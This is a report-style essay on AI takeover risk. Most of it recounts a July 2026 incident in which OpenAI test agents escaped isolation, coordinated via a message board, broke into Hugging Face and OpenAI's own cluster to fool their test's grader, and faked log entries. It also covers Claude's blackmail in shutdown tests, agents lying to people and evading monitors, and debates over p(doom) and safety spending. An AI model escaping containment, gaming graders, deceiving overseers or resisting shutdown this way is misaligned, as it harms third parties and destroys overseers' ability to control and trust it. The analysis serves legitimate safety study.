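The first two rows come from Narayanan and Kapoor, who named forecasting and persuasion as areas where humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. The forecasting prediction is now close to being wrong, though matching the best humans is not the same as outperforming them. Persuasion matters more for control, because a system that could talk people into anything could get around most human safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that existing experiments make persuasion too easy. In one, the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway.

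If AI systems succeeded at open-ended research, people would have less time to adapt. That wouldn't settle the argument over how far capability leads to power, because Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would still hold if AI systems improved themselves. The last row tests that argument most directly. If AI systems grow much more capable and people still find it easy to limit what those systems can reach, the link between capability and power is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares think.

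Several years without a serious AI incident would be harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor would take them as evidence that safeguards work, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned system to behave well until it can take control. Better ways of reading a system's goals from its internal workings would help show whether a well-behaved system shares its developers' aims or is only waiting.

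## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, and what it shows about resisting control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier evidence about whether AI would resist human control came largely from staged experiments, but this attack hit real systems, and the agents left a huge record of their written reasoning.

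Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying that record. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day that OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### From a message board to an attack

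About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which requires an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

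OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May. An agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note for other agents on a shared server that held software packages. Others found the notes and added their own, and by the end of the month agents had used the server to get onto the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to this message board, but they advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the following evening agents had set up a new message board.

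About 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. On 11 July one of them found a way to extract passwords from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part in all. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

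Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. Five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

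### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports said they wanted to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the correct code for any task, having worked out how within hours of setting up the board. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the code and fail them for cheating.

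OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes they had.

Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. For around 30, the main motive was to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work closely, so the order of the motives is more reliable than the exact counts.

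Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. That should help outside the laboratory too, since customers also ask for impossible things.

### Tendency, ability and a lasting aim

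To take over, misaligned AI would need a tendency to get round restrictions, the ability to do so against strong defences, and the aim of holding lasting power. The July attack is good evidence of the tendency, partial evidence of the ability and hardly any evidence of the aim.

| What a takeover would need | What happened in July | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency to get round restrictions | Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it | Most had impossible tasks, and the usual safeguards were off |
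| The ability to beat strong defences | Agents exploited unknown flaws and took over servers at two companies | Nobody was monitoring their reasoning |
| A lasting aim to hold power | Agents sought access and passwords in order to pass a test | The investigation covered one week and one kind of test |

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a real person for access to a dataset, the agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

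The 90% figure applies to agents that had already found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board.

OpenAI also found that the tendency depends heavily on the setting. With the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging, but the risk of an incident may fall by much less, because one agent can start something that hundreds of others join. If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *p* of starting a break-out, the chance that at least one does is

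$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose there are 20,000 agents and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A break-out is then practically certain. Cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, still leaves an 18% chance of a break-out, which is only about five and a half times lower. (These figures are an illustration.)

The agents got past real defences. In a test environment that OpenAI had checked beforehand, they found and combined flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. But no defender was watching closely. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It calculates that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that version knowing what the agents had done, so the estimate may be too favourable. An alert also helps only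 if people act on it, and in June they let the test continue.

The evidence on whether the agents had a lasting aim partly fits the argument about instrumental convergence. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or passwords. OpenAI noticed that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and, without being told to, collected access and information that might be useful to the group.

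Yet the agents treated power as a way to score well on a test. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. A system seeking long-term power would have had strong reason to keep its access.

The agents didn't cling to their own survival either. Some with little running time left volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, and one coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Even so, a group of agents can pursue an aim for longer than any of its members runs, so switching off individual agents may not end it. The agent that founded the message board, for example, passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget, and the newcomer expanded the project.

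### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period up to 13 July. The questions did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the issue that matters most for takeover. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the researchers couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

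The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse around 1,300 transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

This matters for one of their more reassuring findings, that the agents rarely tried to fool people. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer. But human investigators rely on the same records, so agents that wanted to hide something from people could use the same technique, and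 their fakes would be harder to spot.

### Other incidents in 2026

In laboratory tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its continued operation or put its goals in conflict, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. By 2026, more of the evidence came from real systems. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

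Anthropic's cases show a similar tendency on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Claude models attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, then connected them to the internet by mistake, so they reached the targets without breaking out. The misunderstanding is a partial excuse at best. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and still attacked.

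In these cases Claude worked alone, stuck to its task and never tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that no model broke through to outside systems in recent tests with the company's own isolation tools.

In October, Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

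Today's agents can also deceive people. The Claude agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test had a goal as narrow as those of the agents in July, and it lied to a software maintainer because the maintainer stood in its way.

### Oversight is getting harder

Investigators could work out the motives behind the July attack because the agents wrote down their reasoning in something close to plain English. Future agents may not leave such a readable record. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these changes were happening faster than AISI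 had expected.

The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated test environments. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, this is evidence of ability, not of a wish to escape. But it weakens OpenAI's main reassurance about the July break-in, that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have caught them in time. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

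Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat.

### Was this a loss of control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. The July attack doesn't contradict this, because people shut the agents out within days of discovering them, so it doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control. It arguably meets the European Union's broader definition, which includes temporary losses, since agents spent days inside OpenAI's network before anyone there realised.

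OpenAI itself now thinks today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The February judgement covered weaker systems than those in the attack, and companies have released stronger ones since, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

The attack also did not meet the best crux from the 2023 forecasting project, which combined acquiring resources with self-copying and avoiding shutdown. The agents acquired resources, including passwords and the use of other companies' computers. But OpenAI's account mentions no agent copying its own model to an outside computer, and the agents did nothing to stop the mass shutdown on 12 July. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some waited, and one posted a message to let the others know. Wijk and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether such agents could survive on their own if they tried.

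### Whose estimates moved

Cotra, one of the three investigators, found the attack far more severe than she had expected. In her personal view, it went more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and thinks such an operation could grow until it controlled the company and its future models. Her halfway estimate refers to changes in the agents' behaviour, including their cooperation and ambition. The remaining change includes developing an aim that outlasts the test, which may turn out to be the harder part.

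The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was also alarmed, and criticised OpenAI in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* for treating the problem as mostly ordinary. Among sceptics, Dubach argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the roughly 17,600 actions recovered from the attack "do not make a rogue AI", and wanted to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in November and kept their view that people can limit AI's power.

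None of them published takeover probabilities both before and after the attack, so their reactions don't show how far anyone's estimate should move. Carlsmith's calculation gives a rough idea. The attack bears most directly on his third premise, about the difficulty of alignment. Someone who raised the probability of that premise from 40% to 60% because of the attack, and changed nothing else, would raise their overall estimate of takeover from 5% to 7.7%. The hundredfold effect of OpenAI's ordinary safeguards is a reason to raise it by less. Because people ended the attack within days of noticing it, it is weak evidence on the disempowerment premise, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most.

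## The public dispute of September 2026 over a 10% risk of extinction

Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, an argument among AI researchers reached millions of people. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. On X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his warning that AI systems could soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

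Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was right. In a post reprinted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

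Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that neither warning was new. The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked that current staff agreed with Coxon in public. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) wondered whether the post provoked such a strong reaction because it came so soon after the Hugging Face attack, or because of Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

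### What each person was predicting

Journalists soon reported other insiders' warnings alongside Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives figures from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, whose 2023 estimates are given earlier in this report.

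| Who | Figure or wording | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | "Could" | AI kills everyone | End of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic | "Could" | Extinction or something similarly bad | "Next few years" |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
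| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Extinction, in Axios's account | None given |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" |

Amodei's 25% is higher than Hubinger's figure, but it is his estimate of the chance that things go really, really badly, which could happen without killing everyone. He therefore isn't necessarily more worried about extinction than Hubinger.

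Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum, but some headlines reported it as a plain 10%. It is less clear whether the figure applies only if proper safeguards are missing. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that it does, and that Hubinger considers current risks low. Hubinger's post contains no such condition. The condition could make a large difference. If safeguards would remove the danger and there is an even chance that developers adopt them, a 10% risk without safeguards is a 5% risk overall.

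Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's announcement, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and "then most people could die". He didn't say how likely they are to build it that way.

### Where could a figure like 10% come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because the usual ways of arriving at a probability all fail.

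No AI system has ever wiped out a species, so people estimating the risk lack a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that are enough like the new one. An insurer has one, and can count how often similar drivers have crashed. People can use other cases as a substitute, but their estimate then depends on which cases they choose. The species that died out after humans arrived suggest a high figure, while the inventions that people feared and survived suggest a low one.

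Engineers can calculate the load that would bring down a new type of bridge before any such bridge has collapsed, because they rely on well-tested mechanics. No tested theory predicts which goals an AI system will acquire in training, or whether people could contain it. Carlsmith's six premises help people organise their judgements about these questions, but those judgements are still guesses.

Judgement alone can be trustworthy if it has a record of accuracy. A weather forecaster who often says "10%" can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions whose answers were known within a year or two. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and the lightning experiment described earlier suggests that changing the wording can shift such estimates enormously.

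Harford makes the same point through the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose remedy for vague predictions was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. If the event is the death of all humans, Harford observes, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Even survival would teach us little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% risk for the coming decade and another gives 1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so it favours the second by a factor of only

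$$\frac{0.99}{0.90}=1.1$$

An observer who had found them equally credible would now give the second forecaster a 52% chance of being the better guide.

Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones on the AIRO dashboard, which people can observe. Checking forecasts against the smaller disasters could certainly identify forecasters who are badly wrong about AI in general. But estimating the chance of extinction from the chance of a billion-pound loss still requires a theory.

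In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to such numbers because he thinks most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science, assume it is an expert estimate backed by evidence. In the COVID debates, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Hubinger, who left college in 2019, has nothing comparable for extinction.

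The software engineer Bryan Cantrill calls this "Fool's Expertise", in extracts on the blogger Jim Nielsen's site. He argues that experience with language models gives people an authority they haven't earned on other kinds of system. Coxon mentioned bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure without explaining how they would kill everyone, and Cantrill notes that he is not an expert on either, "nor, for that matter, on extinction".

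Gold's point about short careers doesn't apply to Hinton, who found the same 10% reasonable after half a century in the field. Cantrill's objection is harder to answer, because no one person knows enough about AI, biology, infrastructure and government. But it applies equally to someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, so it is a reason to distrust precise figures of any size and doesn't support low ones.

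### A poll about a different danger

Economists do have past cases to draw on for another AI risk. In September 2026 the Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago, asked about AI in one of its regular polls of more than 40 finance professors. Neither of the two statements put to the panel was about extinction. A reader could easily mistake the poll for economists' verdict on extinction, because the Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, introduces the subject with the Anthropic affair and p(doom).

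The Clark Center's *Finance Panel* page gives both statements. The first was that the AI boom has left the stock market and the wider economy substantially more exposed to one source of tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. The second was that suppliers such as Nvidia substantially add to the boom's financial risks when they help finance AI infrastructure.

Finance professors can compare the AI investment boom with those in railways and the internet. Goldman Sachs, which Weldon quotes, expects AI investment to reach 2.8% of US economic output in 2028, while investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5%. Professors could think extinction absurd or share Hubinger's fears whether they agreed with both of the poll's statements or rejected them, so the poll has no bearing on his 10% estimate.

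### What a number adds to a warning

Gold doesn't want researchers to keep quiet. He wants them to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

Christiano's latest warning shows what would be lost. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, assuming that somebody builds powerful AI. Now he sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term, which could mean 2% or 40%, so nobody can tell from his words whether he has become more worried. Defining the words helps. The Clark Center, for example, defines a "substantial" effect in its polls as one large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. That definition wouldn't help much here, because people disagree about how large a risk of extinction has to be before it matters.

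Even rough figures can reveal a disagreement that words would hide. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger put the chance that it will kill everyone by 2036 at more than 10%. His estimate is more than five times as high, for a much worse outcome and a deadline 14 years earlier. Yet both could have signed a statement that AI poses a serious risk. Once they see the gap, they can ask each other what explains it.

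Gold concedes that such numbers can help people compare and update their beliefs. He objects mainly to using them in public, and that objection has some merit. Inside a lab, Axios explains, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Researchers could avoid much of the confusion by saying that the figure is a personal judgement and giving their main reasons for it.

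Another reply to the critics is that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to state them, because every policy implies something about them. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent an accident that costs *L*. If *p* is the probability of the accident, the precaution is worth its cost when

$$p\,L > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A company might be able to rule out a $10 billion accident by delaying a new model for a month, at a cost of $200 million. If it weighs only these costs and releases the model on time, it is acting as though the chance of the accident is below 2%, even if it says that chance is impossible to forecast. A regulator that acts only on risks with reliable figures is treating all other risks as zero.

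This argument shows less than it first appears to. The company's choice reveals only whether it thinks the probability is above or below 2%, and people who believe 3% and 60% would both delay. Governments also consider things besides expected costs, such as what the law allows and whether the public has consented to a risk. Some measures, such as better defences against cyberattacks, make sense at almost any probability. The exact figure matters most for expensive measures such as a long pause in AI development, but it is also least reliable for those decisions.

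Harford doubts that even an accurate figure would be enough. He recounts how a maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a single figure of 10% combines the risk of a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen with the risk of an AI system escaping its developers. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop the terrorist but would do much less to prevent the escape. Separate figures for each route, or for each step as in Carlsmith's calculation, are more useful here than a single p(doom).

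### A range in place of a point

People can admit ignorance and still give numbers by stating a range, which philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probability. Someone whose evidence doesn't favour any particular figure between 1% and 20% can say "1% to 20%" without implying that 10% is better supported than 5%.

A range can still be enough to make some decisions. If the risk is between 1% and 20%, a precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.5% is justified, and one worth taking only above 30% is not. If the threshold is 5%, the range doesn't settle the decision, and people need a further rule. A cautious rule is to act on the top of the range. A more permissive rule allows either choice, so people can decide on other grounds, such as whether they can reverse the decision later. People who follow the cautious rule also have to apply it to the precaution itself, since a long pause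 in AI research could have bad consequences too.

Evidence can also change a range. Suppose an incident is twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. Observing that incident doubles the odds of catastrophe, so a range of 1% to 20% becomes about 2% to 33%.

Choosing the ends of the range is difficult. A range that covered all published estimates would run from below 0.01% to above 99% and would settle very little. Someone who claimed complete ignorance and said "0% to 100%" could never narrow that range, because evidence cannot change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. So people have to rule out some figures as unreasonable, and they will disagree about which. That is still easier than defending one number, and the disagreement shows where they lack evidence.

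Hubinger's ">10%" gives only the lower limit of such a range, so it is consistent with both 11% and 95%. An upper limit would have shown readers how unsure he was.

### Do company staff gain from alarm?

Some critics thought the warnings were a sales pitch, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Critics also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Forecasts often serve purposes other than accuracy, as in the story Harford retells of an astrologer who escaped execution by predicting that he would die three days before the king.

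Coxon, by contrast, acted against his own financial interests. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which could gain if alarm makes the industry look more valuable, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had mostly stayed for years and presumably kept their stock.

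Hubinger kept his job, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that his statement was neither a leak nor a disgruntled exit. The statement would be strange advertising, since few companies tell investors just before a share sale that they have no plan for controlling their main product. A desire for favorable regulation doesn't explain it well either. An established company might gain from rules that are expensive to follow, but Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promoting a ban on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic from building what it is racing to build. Axios's reporters add that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried in conversations over several months.

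All this is good evidence that the researchers mean what they say, but they could still be wrong. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. People who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in alignment, where they work with colleagues who share the fear. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. That may be because they see more, or because worried people founded Anthropic and promoted others who agreed with them. Coxon himself thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes distorted his colleagues' view of the competition.

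He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. His charge that neither company is "acting responsibly" is therefore a judgement about the race itself, which outsiders can assess as well as he can. They can't easily see how unreleased models behave. Coxon said it was "just a daily fact" of working with these systems that they detect when somebody is testing them. Independent evaluators with access to the models can check this claim, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on safety tests.

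## Charles Jones's calculation of how much to spend on reducing the risk

Governments have to set budgets for reducing the danger from AI before experts agree on how likely it is. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford University economist Charles I. Jones (2025) concluded that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its output each year, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion. He reached this figure assuming a risk of only 1% and without counting future generations. His case for spending much more than today is sound, but his percentages are too high because of a mismatch of units.

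Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay to reduce small risks of death, expressed per death avoided. US agencies use about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head (about $86,000). If the danger could arrive at any time in the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that period at $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of output per head. Measures that remove only part of the risk are worth less.

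Jones compares this with Covid-19. In response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the US gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly because people cut back their economic activity. A 1% risk from AI is about three times as large. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home could also be fairly confident that they were lowering their own risk, whereas nobody knows an equally reliable way to lower the risk from AI.

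### The model

In Jones's model, people spend a share *x* of their income on safety every year for *T* years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the danger is over. With spending *x*, the probability of extinction is

$$\delta(x)=(1-\phi)\,\delta_0+\phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x},\qquad \alpha=-T\ln(1-\xi)$$

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, which he sets at 1%, and *φ* is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, which he sets at half. The effectiveness of spending, *ξ*, is the fraction of that removable risk that would disappear if the US spent a whole year's output on safety. He sets this at half too, so spending that much would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He chose these values as plausible starting points and didn't estimate them from data.

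The best share is the one at which another dollar spent on safety does as much good as another dollar of consumption:

$$e^{\alpha x}=\alpha\,\phi\,\delta_0\,v\,(1-x)^2$$

The variable *v* is the value, in years of consumption, of the life people would have left after the danger has passed. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live would have only 30 left after a decade, and Jones also discounts the future slightly. Together, these adjustments bring *v* down to about 122. As spending rises, the left side of the equation grows because each dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side shrinks because people miss each dollar more when they have less to live on.

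With *T* at ten years, the two sides meet at 15.8% of output a year.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of output per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% | 0.62% |
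| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. On average, the best share of output to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. The best share was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he allowed a risk of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

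The 8.1% is an average of the best budgets for different sets of inputs, each calculated as if the inputs were known. A government doesn't know the inputs, so it has to choose one budget that does reasonably well across the possible inputs, and that budget may not be 8.1%.

The best spending is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate condition for this is

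$$\xi\,T\times\phi\,\delta_0\,v<1$$

With the baseline values, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if spending is only a fifth as effective, if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. So it can be right to spend nothing on a serious danger if spending wouldn't reduce it.

### Ten years of spending, counted as one

The baseline answer can't be right as it stands, because the spending would cost more than the most it could achieve is worth. Spending 15.8% of output every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' output. Spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, which is worth 0.005 × 122, or about 0.6 of a year's output.

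The equation measures the value of life in single years of consumption, but *x* is a share of ten years' income, so the equation counts a decade of sacrifice as one year. Dividing *v* by *T* corrects this. The first dollar of safety spending then returns about 42 cents instead of $4.20, and the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero. Jones used the same figures in his conference slides in August 2025. In the abstract of his published chapter, he still writes that spending at least 1% can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

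A result from information security supports a similar conclusion. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In Jones's baseline, the loss that money could prevent is worth 60% of a year's output, so the limit would be about 22% of a year's output, or 2.2% a year for ten years.

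| Risk of extinction over ten years | Jones's equation as published | With all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of output per year | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

(Only the 15.8% and 23.2% in the middle column are Jones's own figures. The others come from solving his equation, with and without the correction.)

After the correction, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The best amount to spend would be zero in most of his main simulations, which only cover risks up to 2%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% within ten years, as Evan Hubinger does, would get the same 15.8% that Jones got from a 1% risk. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is harder to use here because it covers either the next hundred years or an unlimited period.

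The corrected zero is fragile too, because it depends on the shape of the curve. Jones's curve makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the hundredth. If researchers do the most promising work first, the early money should achieve much more. He also gives a simpler rule that allows for this:

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\,\delta\,v$$

In this rule, *s* is the share of output spent, *δ* is the risk, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for *η* and multiplies 0.01 × 1% × 180 to get 1.8% of output. Counting all ten years of cost reduces this to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year. For the same 1% risk, the best budget is nothing on one curve and $56 billion a year on the other, and there is no data for judging which curve is more accurate.

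### Is extinction the sum of everyone's deaths?

Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from wages or surveys. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that these often involve risks of death of around 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with that much added risk, on average one of them will die, and together they will have received $10 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would accept death for $10 million, or could pay that much to avoid it.

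Jones applies the figure to a risk a hundred times larger. People can afford to pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, but many couldn't find $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, so the amount they would pay probably grows more slowly than the risk. His model accounts for some of this, because people in it value their remaining consumption more as they spend more on reducing the risk.

Jones also assumes that everyone dying would be as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Danial Lashkari questions this in a *Discussion* of the paper. Extinction would also end families, cultures and everything people hope to leave behind, which suggests that the sum is too low. But governments have behaved as if extinction were less bad than that sum.

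Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examined US spending on protection from asteroids. The US has spent at most about $3 billion since 2015, and in 2022 NASA knocked a harmless asteroid off its path. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the risk of a strike fatal to much or all of the US, which lowers each American's risk of death over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths avoided, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's figure for avoiding one death is $7.5 million, since people would have fewer years left by then.

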